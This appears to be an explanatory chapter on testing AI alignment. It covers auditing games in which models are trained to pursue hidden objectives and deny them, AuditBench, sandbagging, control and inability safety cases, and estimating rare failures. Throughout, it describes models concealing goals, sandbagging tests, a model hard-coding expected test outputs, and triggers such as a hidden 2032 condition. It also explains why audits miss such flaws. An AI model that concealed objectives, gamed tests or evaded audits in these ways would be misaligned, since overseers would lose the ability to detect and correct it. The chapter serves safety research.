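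Some stress tests produce results that favor the method being tested. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the input contained a password, then checked whether further training could bring out the ability without the password. Training on expert demonstrations often did, and it sometimes brought out abilities that the demonstrations did not cover.

### What a failed search shows

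Shah and colleagues acknowledge that stress tests typically give no strong guarantees, because an attack that nobody tried might have succeeded. The tests are better at finding weaknesses than at showing that a system is aligned. Shah and colleagues still count a failed search by a capable and motivated team as some evidence of robustness.

A simple case shows how much evidence an unsuccessful search provides. Suppose testers make n attempts to find a failure, attackers later make m attempts of the same kind, and a successful attempt is equally likely to fall anywhere among the n + m. If exactly one attempt works, the chance that it is one of the attackers' is m/(n + m). If several work, the chance that the testers miss all of them is smaller. Before anyone starts, the chance that the testers find nothing and an attacker then succeeds is therefore at most m/(n + m).

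This limit is 50% if the two sides make equally many attempts. To bring it down to 1%, the testers must make 99 times as many attempts as the attackers. No test team can do that for a system with a billion users, so its attempts have to be better than the attackers'. Shah and colleagues recommend giving testers unrealistic advantages. For example, when testing safeguards against misuse, the developer could tell the testers exactly how the safeguards work, or loosen them. They also suggest keeping the testers separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. Such advantages help only if they outweigh the attackers' larger number of attempts and any ideas the attackers have that the testers didn't think of.

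### A hidden objective with a known answer

An audit that finds nothing leaves a similar doubt about whether the auditors would have found a flaw if there were one. Researchers can reduce this doubt by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. They can also use this method to estimate how often misaligned models pass a test, a rate that was assumed in the earlier filter calculations.

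Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported such an experiment at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They wanted a model that pursued a particular objective rather than one with a few odd habits. They chose the objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, even when users would not want it.

The researchers first invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish, and penalizing answers that tell people to see a doctor. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, on artificial documents that presented the errors as scientific findings, including news stories, company memos and papers about a fictional Oxford study. Next they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, leaving out the other five.

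After the second stage, the model exploited the other five errors much more often than before, which it should not have done if it had learned only 47 habits. The researchers also showed it news articles, one of which reported a new reward-model error, and asked about a different article. The model tended to exploit the new error in its answer, and did so more than when the article attributed the preference to mathematicians or academic reviewers. Versions not trained on the artificial documents did this much less. Together, the results are good evidence that the model had a general tendency to please reward models.

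At first the model sometimes admitted its objective when asked, so the researchers also trained it not to. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then had about a day to investigate the model for anything concerning. After that, the organisers would show them one strange behaviour, a habit of ending poems with lines about the poem itself. They would ask each team what caused it and what other behaviours had the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the habit to reward-model errors and name more than 90% of the 52.

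| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Elapsed working hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | over 14 | over 70 |

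Team 1's only active member used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. After examining almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was strongly active on the artificial documents. Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. Across hundreds of samples, the team started answers as if the model were making private notes, and noticed mentions of reward models and an Oxford study.

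All three successful teams solved the game by finding the artificial documents, which made up 0.01% of the main collection of training text they received. Team 4 had no training data and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The team could have succeeded in principle, since the model would describe the fictional study in detail to anyone who asked about it by name.

### How much the game proves

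The score of three out of four is less precise than it sounds. The organisers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders. When one member solved the game in 90 minutes, they put that member and anyone who had seen the solution into Team 1, and everyone else into Team 2. Under the original plan, the score would have been two out of three. Even if we treat the three teams with training data as a random sample, three successes out of three are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%. The teams also all investigated the same model, so we cannot tell from the result how often such teams would find other flaws.

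The role of the sparse autoencoder is also uncertain. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that Team 1's success at first astonished the company, because the tool seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. The researchers later entered the same sentence into an ordinary search by meaning, which doesn't use the model's internals, and it found the documents equally well. The autoencoder did better in other cases. For example, searching with an omelette recipe that included chocolate found only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors.

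The game was unrealistically easy in one respect, because a real model's training data may contain no documents that explain what is wrong with it. Marks and colleagues found that even with an empty prompt, 2.4% of the model's samples revealed information about the errors. Team 3 had tried this during the game but overlooked the few brief mentions it obtained. The game may have been unrealistically hard in another respect, because the researchers had trained the model to hide its flaw, and an ordinary flaw might not come with such training.

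More games of this kind would give a better estimate, but they are expensive, and people cannot play again once they know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game with ten models and a single team of auditors, in which the planted flaw was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. It concludes that such games reveal how methods fail but cannot provide detection rates. It also warns that a method that works once researchers know which models are flawed might not have helped the blind team win.

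### AuditBench

Researchers can have an AI agent repeat an audit as often as they like, because each run starts with no memory of the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used repeated audits to measure how well different auditing tools work. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another quietly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

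The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on fictional documents that described it. They then trained each version not to admit the behaviour, once with a weaker method and once with a stronger one, which produced 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their announcement that, before this second round of training, the models trained on conversations admitted their behaviour on about 9% of test prompts and those trained on documents on about 51%. The stronger method reduced these figures to about 1% and 2% in the first release.

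The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
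|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results of automated audits by Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

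The three best tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it has learned to keep the secret. None of them examines the model's internals. For example, when the agent had such a model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it. The agent rarely identified the behaviour when it could only chat with the model.

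Sparse autoencoders also helped in some cases. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without them and in 8 with them. Sheshadri and colleagues had used 12 of the 56 models, including this one, to adjust their tools, and the published results include those 12. The comparison is therefore not a fully held-out test, and some of the rates may be slightly too high.

### A good tool in the hands of an agent

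Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without involving the agent, whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations for it.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent had a tool for making the model continue plain text, it never used the tool. The helper model made up for this by generating up to 100 varied prompts at once, which is why the same technique gave 35% without a helper and 58% with one.

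Some tools distracted the agent. Models whose internal activity had been pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults. When the agent had results from Petri, the automated auditing tool described earlier, it questioned the model directly only about a third as often. With Petri, it found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone, but it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and few of the planted behaviours resemble that.

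At other times the agent saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just produced the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never discovered the cheating. The human auditors who overlooked what the empty prompt produced made a similar mistake. A developer who describes the tools used in an audit has not shown that the auditors could use them.

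### How the way of planting a flaw changes the result

The same 14 behaviours were much harder to find in some models than in others. Averaged over all sets of tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the models trained on documents with the weaker training against admissions, and in 22.2% on the models trained on conversations with the stronger training against admissions. The best tool succeeded in 82.6% to 86.6% of runs on the models trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% on the other models. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 made the results worse.

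These figures measure only how often the agent found a flaw that was there. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, and the agent always submits ten guesses, so the results don't show how often an audit would raise a false alarm about a sound model. A developer using an audit as a filter needs both rates. Even if every sound model passed, passing an audit that catches 58% of flawed models would raise the chance of alignment in the earlier example from 10% to only 21%.

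The first version of AuditBench also contained a flaw that nobody had planted. The researchers scanned 11,060 records of the agent's investigations and found that some models continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's reply. The cause was an error in the data for the stronger training against admissions. The researchers corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst model, the share of responses flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. Inspection succeeded here, but the fault was conspicuous and frequent, and the models hadn't been selected for hiding it.

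### Why a measured rate may not carry over

A developer needs to know how often auditors would miss the flaws that her own training produces, and that rate could be higher or lower than the one measured in a study with planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave recognisable traces, which would make planted flaws easier to find than flaws that develop gradually. Training the model not to admit to planted flaws may make them harder to find. The success rate more than halved between the easiest and hardest groups even though the behaviours were the same, and nobody knows which group, if any, a flaw in a frontier model would resemble.

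Selection makes the problem worse. Suppose that an audit catches 90% of flawed models of the usual kind, making independent mistakes on them each time it is run, but that 1 flawed model in 100 has an unusual flaw it can never find. The audit catches 89% of flawed models picked at random. It catches 82% of those that have already passed once, 45% of those that have passed twice, and only 8% of those that have passed three times. The same audit catches a smaller share each time because it has already removed most of the flawed models it can catch, and after three passes most of those that remain have the flaw it cannot find.

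A long search that keeps only models that pass has the same effect, and the repeated corrections described earlier can have it too. A study of planted flaws might give no warning, because the researchers have to think of the flaws first. Even if they could draw 14 kinds at random from the flaws that training produces, they would have an 87% chance of missing the unusual kind.

Planted flaws are still useful for showing that an audit is inadequate. If auditors miss a flaw that researchers consider realistic, the developer has no reason to trust them to find a similar one she doesn't know about. If they catch it, she has ruled out only the simplest way the audit could fail. She can learn more by measuring how often auditors catch planted flaws in models that have already passed her other tests, and by having people who did not design the audit choose new flaws for each round.

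### What developers can claim

Shah and colleagues accept that there is no reliable way to measure how misaligned a model is. They describe two kinds of safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) as the most concrete available, and neither requires the model to be aligned. An inability case argues that the model couldn't cause a given harm even if it tried, while a control case argues that safeguards such as monitoring would stop it.

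A control case partly avoids the problem of planted flaws. Human testers take the place of the model and try to get harmful actions past the safeguards, so the argument doesn't depend on how often training produces a harmful model. It does require the testers to be at least as good at getting past the safeguards as the model would be, which becomes harder to ensure as models improve. Shah and colleagues expect that inability and control will probably not be enough for highly capable systems.

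DeepMind argued in a safety case that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means pursuing its own goals while hiding them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concludes that the case "does not yet justify its conclusion in the strong form stated". DeepMind relied on the model's poor results in tests of situational awareness, meaning its knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. But a model with this awareness might do badly on purpose, so the results show only the least that it can do. The reviewers object that the argument assumes the inability it is supposed to demonstrate.

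The reviewers also question how much the tests cover. DeepMind says situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models, using those facts and seeking new information, but the safety case includes no argument that the tests cover all three. Several tests measure overlapping abilities, so counting them as independent evidence would overstate their combined weight. The reviewers applied the steps of a stress test to the argument itself and found that its evidence might have looked the same if the conclusion were false, though none of this shows that the model could scheme.

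OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, were narrower. The perfect score for staying within scope comes from one test, and checking it requires no assumptions about hidden goals. For the same reason, the score is weak evidence for anything beyond behaviour in similar tasks.

### Testing the training process

In a short talk, *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025), Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, suggested testing the process that produces a model rather than the finished model. By process, he means the program that carries out all the training. Developers would run the same program in many simulated environments. One might produce a language model, another might produce a chess player, and a third might be set on Mars. Each environment would have its own artificial training data, simulated inhabitants and rule for determining whether the result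 counts as a failure.

The rule can cover whatever the designers care about, from unfair decisions to an AI system taking control. A simulation can also continue after the model goes into use, so the designers can see long-term consequences, including disasters that nobody could risk in reality. They don't need to recognise a hidden goal in the model if they can see what it eventually does.

The earlier guarantee for fresh tests also applies here, with environments in place of inputs. If a process succeeds in 300 random environments, we can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 1% of all environments. A developer who compares a thousand processes on the same environments and picks one that never failed needs about 990 environments for the same guarantee.

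The proposal addresses two problems from earlier in this section. The flaws arise from the training process itself, so nobody has to think of them and plant them. The test also includes any search that is part of the training process. For example, if the program trains a thousand models and keeps the one with the best score on an alignment test, every environment contains that whole search, and a selected model that only looked aligned counts as a failure once it does harm.

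However, the guarantee applies only to environments drawn from the same distribution, and the developer cares about the real world, which she didn't draw from it. Kalai acknowledges that designers would have to invent a distribution from which the real world is a plausible sample. He argues that a wide range of simulations is more likely to reveal problems than a single attempt to copy reality, which gives no guarantee if the copy is wrong. This seems right, but no number of simulated successes can show that the range is wide enough.

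Cost is another obstacle, because every environment needs its own training run. At $1 million each, 300 runs would cost $300 million, and a model trained for $1 million might be too weak to fail the way a frontier model would. The simulations would also have to be complex enough for the important failures to occur, and the failure rules would have to catch those failures without rejecting every process. Kalai had not written a paper on the proposal when he gave the talk. He said that making it efficient was an open problem, and that even a working method would help only if developers agreed to use it.

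## Estimating failures too rare to sample

The tests described so far either wait for a failure or search for an input that causes one. Showing by random testing that a model fails less than once in a billion inputs would take about 3 billion tests without a failure. Several researchers have therefore tried to estimate the rate of failures that nobody has seen. The candidates in this section are first inputs to a single model, then trained models that developers choose between using such estimates, and finally plans or control programs.

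### An assistant that must never fail

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) introduces the problem with an imaginary AI assistant that suggests what to do when engineers describe a project. Its suggestions are nearly always safe, but on a few inputs it would suggest something that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, assumes that a program can recognise such suggestions. This catastrophe detector can be used in training, but it takes too much compute to run on everything the assistant suggests afterwards.

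Random testing could miss the dangerous inputs even with billions of projects, and testers who search for them can miss them too, as the previous section explained. Retraining the assistant on the inputs that testers find may not change how it behaves on the ones they miss.

The hardest case is a model that misbehaves only under a condition testers can't produce. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the Center's work, Hilton (2025) describes a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032. Until then it behaves exactly as its developer wants. Testers can change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but a capable model may notice other details that don't fit, such as an unlikely president. A condition based on a cryptographic hash function would be even harder to produce. Such a function turns any input into a string that is quick to calculate but practically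 impossible to work back from. If a model misbehaved only on inputs with one particular hash, testers could read the condition in its code and still be unable to find an input that met it.

Hilton suggests that testers describe a wide range of inputs instead of finding the right one. If they don't know who will be president in 2032, they can fill in the name at random, along with every other detail they are unsure of. Perhaps one set of articles in a trillion would convince the model. Testers wouldn't find that set by sampling, but if they could calculate from the model's internals that it misbehaves once in a trillion cases, they would have discovered the danger.

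Such an estimate could be useful even if it were off by a factor of a thousand. A harmless assistant would almost never produce a workable plan for a doomsday device by accident, whereas a deceptive one would produce such plans on purpose whenever the articles fooled it. But the catastrophe detector has to be very accurate. If it wrongly flags one harmless suggestion in a million, and the deceptive model produces a real doomsday plan once in a billion, the rates at which it flags the two models differ by only 0.1%. The Center acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to build an accurate enough detector.

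### Importance sampling

Importance sampling measures the rate of a rare event by making the event more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model fails only when three particular words fill the first three places of its input, and each word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in its place. The failure rate is 1 in a billion. If a tester raises each word's chance to 1 in 2, the model fails on one input in eight. Each failing input is now 500 × 500 × 500, or 125 million, times as likely as before, so the tester counts each failure as one 125-millionth of a failure. An eighth divided by 125 million is 1 in a billion, the original failure rate.

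In general, if p(x) is an input's original probability and q(x) is its probability under the tester's new distribution, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x), and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these values divided by the number of inputs drawn. In the example, the tester can measure the rate to within about 8% with a thousand inputs from the new distribution, while a thousand from the original distribution would almost certainly include no failures.

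The tester has to know roughly where the failures are. Suppose the same model also fails on three other words, which appear together once in 10 million inputs. The new distribution makes those words rarer, so only about one run in 80,000 would include them. Nearly every run would put the failure rate at 1 in a billion, with a small margin of error, when the true rate is about a hundred times higher. The method is still correct on average, because the rare run that includes the other words gives an enormous overestimate, but that doesn't help a developer who carries out only one run. For the model that waits for 2032, the estimate is zero if the search never triggers the condition.

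### Extrapolating from activations

The alternative is to study the model's internal processes on ordinary inputs and calculate how often they would produce a failure. A neural network works in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. A language model uses the last activations to give every token (a word or piece of a word) a score. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, a tester can record how far a forbidden token's score falls below the highest score among the other tokens on each input. If these shortfalls follow a bell curve with a mean six standard deviations above zero, the model should pick the forbidden token about once in a billion inputs.

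That calculation relies on the bell curve being accurate in its extreme tail, and Hilton reports that it was not. He and Gabriel Wu therefore developed quadratic logit decomposition, a method that assumes less about the distribution's shape. They split the last activations from each input into two parts, chosen to be uncorrelated, and combine the first part from every input with the second part from every other. A sample of 65,536 inputs gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting trick makes it unnecessary to check them one by one. The estimate is the share of combinations in which the forbidden token ranks first.

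The method treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. Suppose a failure requires one unusual feature in each part, and each feature occurs in 1 of 10,000 inputs. If the features are independent, the failure rate is 1 in 100 million. The rate is 1 in 10,000 if they always occur together and zero if they never do.

### Tests on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares these methods on one-, two- and four-layer transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Each method estimated the probability of a harmless event, in which the model gives a particular token the highest score. Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of random input, including English words and fragments of program code, and chose each token in an input independently of the others.

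Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model. A random sample of that size would contain, on average, less than one case of even the most common target.

| Method | How it works | Result |
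|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, tokens changed separately | Raises the chance of each input token that pushes up the target's score | Among the best two, better on smaller models |
| Importance sampling, random walk | Changes one input token at a time, favouring inputs that score the target highly | Among the best two, better on larger models |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Recombines two parts of the activations | Third |
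| Bell curve | Extrapolates the target's shortfall | Barely better than a constant guess |

Wu and Hilton think the random walk did better on larger models because those models respond more to combinations of tokens. They adapted the random walk from an attack that searches for prompts that break a model's safeguards, so importance sampling benefits directly from progress in adversarial testing. It also shares the weakness of such testing, because it has to find failures before it can estimate how often they occur.

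Some methods returned zero for many targets, and the scoring formula doesn't work for zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. A developer estimating the probability of a real failure would have no true probabilities to fit the formula to.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. They also added a method that approaches the failure in stages. It draws many sets of activations from a fitted distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve, then repeatedly keeps those closest to the failure and copies them with small random changes. If a tenth survive each of nine rounds, the estimate is (1/10)⁹, or 1 in a billion.

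Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest targets, which is the most dangerous error in a safety test. Which of the other methods did best depended on how heavily each kind of error was weighted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did best because it usually overestimated. A developer who wants to avoid false reassurance might therefore prefer it, although a method that overestimates every risk will also lead her to reject good models.

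The true probabilities in these experiments are uncertain at the low end. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the standard error is roughly half the estimate. The new method can also count activations that no actual text would produce. A bigger limitation is that picking one token from a random jumble is very different from planning a doomsday device. A 2026 study by Rico Angell and colleagues, described by Parulekar and Liu, comes closer to real use. To estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question, the researchers alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from that version and reweight them. This needs far fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, but it covers one question at a time and doesn't identify which questions to worry about.

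### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer may care more about how risk grows as more people use her model than about one tiny probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to forecast this growth from a small test. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Even if no query in a test produces a harmful answer, some will have higher elicitation probabilities than others.

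Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest that a developer should expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. On a graph of −ln(−ln Q) against ln n, this is a straight line, so they fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. In the following invented example, the first two rows come from a test and the others are forecasts.

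| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

No query in the test would have looked worrying, but someone who sent a million queries could expect to find one that works about once in 15 attempts. Harm may also become likely over many queries, even if no single query is likely to cause it.

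The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. The researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because they could calculate it without repeated sampling. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by a factor of about 250. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

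Errors were much smaller when the researchers studied multiple-choice questions about a model seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions that set the model up for a particular job. Forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by a factor of about 1.15 on average, and by about 1.5 when no instruction in the test had pushed that chance above one half. But answers to multiple-choice questions may not match how a model acts.

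The formula depends on Jones and colleagues' assumption that the highest of many random values follows a Gumbel distribution, one of three types possible under fairly general conditions. They also need the ten highest values in the test to belong to the same tail as the highest values in deployment. They support the assumption partly by an analogy with how language models improve as training grows, but mostly by the fact that the forecasts work.

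A model with a hidden trigger would violate this assumption. If one query in a million meets the trigger and always causes harm, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including one, while a deployment of a million queries will probably include at least one. The ten highest probabilities in the test would contain no sign of the trigger. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale and only queries from the same source as the test. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and expected a billion would have to extend the line a thousand times further than anyone has checked. Attackers who learned from their failures would also send different kinds of queries from those in the test.

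### When the estimate chooses the model

Hilton proposes using estimates of rare failures to select models, and Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to lower its own estimated failure rate. Both uses optimize the estimate as a proxy for the true failure rate, and a method that is accurate on ordinary models may be badly wrong about models that look exceptionally safe.

The optimiser's curse alone could be large. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, the typical spread of errors from one target to another ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the method and model. Suppose a developer compares a thousand models that all fail once in 100 million inputs, using an estimator whose errors follow a bell curve with a spread of one order of magnitude. Her lowest estimate will be about 3.2 orders of magnitude too low, so she will choose a model that seems to fail less than once in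 100 billion inputs.

Training can do more damage, depending on the method. To lower an importance-sampling estimate, the developer finds inputs that cause failures and trains the model on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. Once the search finds no more failures, the estimate is zero and training has nothing left to correct. For the model that waits for 2032, this would be true from the start. Extrapolating from activations can produce a positive estimate without any failing inputs, so the Center is still interested in it even though importance sampling has given better results.

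But training can also lower that kind of estimate by exploiting its assumptions. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network that calculates the same complicated yes-or-no answer in two layers and fails if the two results agree. They always agree, but an estimator that models one layer at a time may treat them as independent coin tosses and put the failure rate at 50%. If the network did this with 30 different answers and failed when all 30 pairs agreed, it would still fail every time, but the estimate would be about 1 in a billion. If the mechanism ran on only one input in 10 million, random tests would rarely reveal it, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of about a billion.

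A developer can't check the estimate with a held-out test, because the failure is too rare to observe in the model she has chosen. She can measure an estimator's accuracy on harmless events with known probabilities, as Wu and Hilton did, but training will not have pushed the model to hide those events. A second estimator based on different assumptions would help, provided it played no part in training.

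### The Center's plan

The Center hopes to build an estimator that stays accurate under this pressure. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one staff member's personal account, describes four steps:

1. Watch the model's training and detect structure as training adds it.
2. Turn that structure into "advice", meaning extra information that an estimator can use.
3. Estimate the probability of catastrophe from the model's weights, the advice and a description of its inputs.
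4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

The estimator has to be what the Center calls mechanistic. The Center has no formal definition of the word, but the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. For example, suppose someone wants to estimate how many whole numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors, and finds that 60 of the 100 she checks do. Extrapolating from that sample would give 60% for all the numbers. A mechanistic estimator would start from a reason to expect half, count the 100 known results exactly, and keep the estimate for the rest at half. The scientist's argument about numbers written with 0s and 1s in several bases was similar, since it relied on how digits should behave and not on a sample.

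Such an estimate depends on its assumptions, which advice is supposed to correct. For example, a model might cause a catastrophe when its input meets 100 conditions, each of which a random input meets with probability 7/8. If the conditions are independent, an input meets all of them about 1.6 times in a million. But if a particular switch satisfies every condition whenever it is on, and it is on half the time, the true rate is at least 50%. Treating the conditions as random would be disastrous if training had selected them to hold together, though it would be reasonable if they really were random.

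The Center is hopeful because the information about this selection must have existed during training. Training found the conditions efficiently, so another process using a similar amount of computation might record why they fit together. The finished model may not reveal this. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from watching its inputs and outputs. If training produced a model like that, inspecting it afterwards would be futile, so the Center plans to start by watching the training.

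This is a reasonable argument for where to look, but it doesn't show that the estimator can keep up with the model. The last step of the plan trains the model against the estimate, so the estimator would also have to detect any structure this training adds that would mislead it.

The clearest progress is on the third step, for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Center, presents a method for simple networks with random weights and inputs that follow a bell curve. (This Wu is Wilson Wu, not the co-author of the earlier experiments.) The method starts with the average and spread of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any samples through the network. It can also track more detailed measures of how the activations depart from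 a bell curve.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers only certain simple activation functions (the rules by which a layer transforms its numbers), but the experiments used a standard one. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer. They also used the estimates to train one small network to imitate another, which shows that a network can be trained on a mechanistic estimate in a simple case.

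Language models, however, have a great deal of learned structure to discover, which random networks lack. In his 2025 talk, Hilton said the Center had not shown that mechanistic methods can match sampling on realistic trained transformers. According to the staff member's account, the work on finding structure has "a lot of half-baked thoughts" and not one non-trivial example that the Center fully understands. The Center has spent little time on realistic inputs or on what behaviour to reward. It therefore has a promising estimator for random networks, which pose no risk, but no tested way to keep an estimator accurate when training optimizes against it.

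### Proof as the limiting case

A proof that no failure exists would remove the need to estimate the failure rate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes how this might work for AI. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof others can check that the system meets the specification within the world model.

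For the railway with twenty switches from an earlier section, the world model would describe the tracks, how the switches respond and how trains move. The specification might be that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. A proof that a control program meets this specification would cover every setting, including the single one that leads to a crash, which random tests would probably miss. Within the world model, no amount of optimisation pressure could make the program cause a crash. The limit R × *p* from earlier is zero when *p* is zero, however large R is.

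A developer can also use a proof verifier as a filter or a training target without making its results less reliable, which may not be true of an estimate. If the verifier accepts only valid proofs, a program that passes meets the specification whether it was her first attempt or her billionth, even if an AI system she doesn't trust wrote both the program and the proof. A flaw in the verifier would undermine this guarantee, and a strong search might find one, but a proof checker can be a small program that people examine carefully.

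The search can still exploit the other two parts, the specification and the world model. A control program that stops every train forever meets the specification. So does one that keeps trains apart by sending them at full speed through a crowded level crossing, if the specification doesn't mention people. The world model might assume that switches always move on command, although ice sometimes jams them. If the developer asks for the fastest timetable that has a proof, the search may favour timetables that rely on split-second switching, where that mistake matters most.

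Dalrymple and colleagues also count an upper limit on the probability of harm as a guarantee. Any doubt about the world model is also doubt about that limit. If a proof puts the risk below 1 in a billion, but the developer is only 99% sure that the model is accurate enough, she can be sure only that the risk is below about 1%. She can make the model more conservative, for instance by letting any switch jam at any time, but then fewer useful timetables will have a proof.

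Proving something about every input to a large neural network may also be infeasible. The Center points out that even estimating a failure rate accurately is computationally intractable in general. The network could instead write a simpler control program, so that the proof has to cover only that program. This could work for a railway, because engineers can define a collision and know a lot about how trains move. An assistant that advises on any engineering project would need a world model covering almost everything its suggestions could affect, and a specification of large-scale harm. The Center's estimators would need a similar definition of harm for their catastrophe detector, so replacing proof with estimation makes the verifier's job easier but doesn't solve the problem of defining harm.
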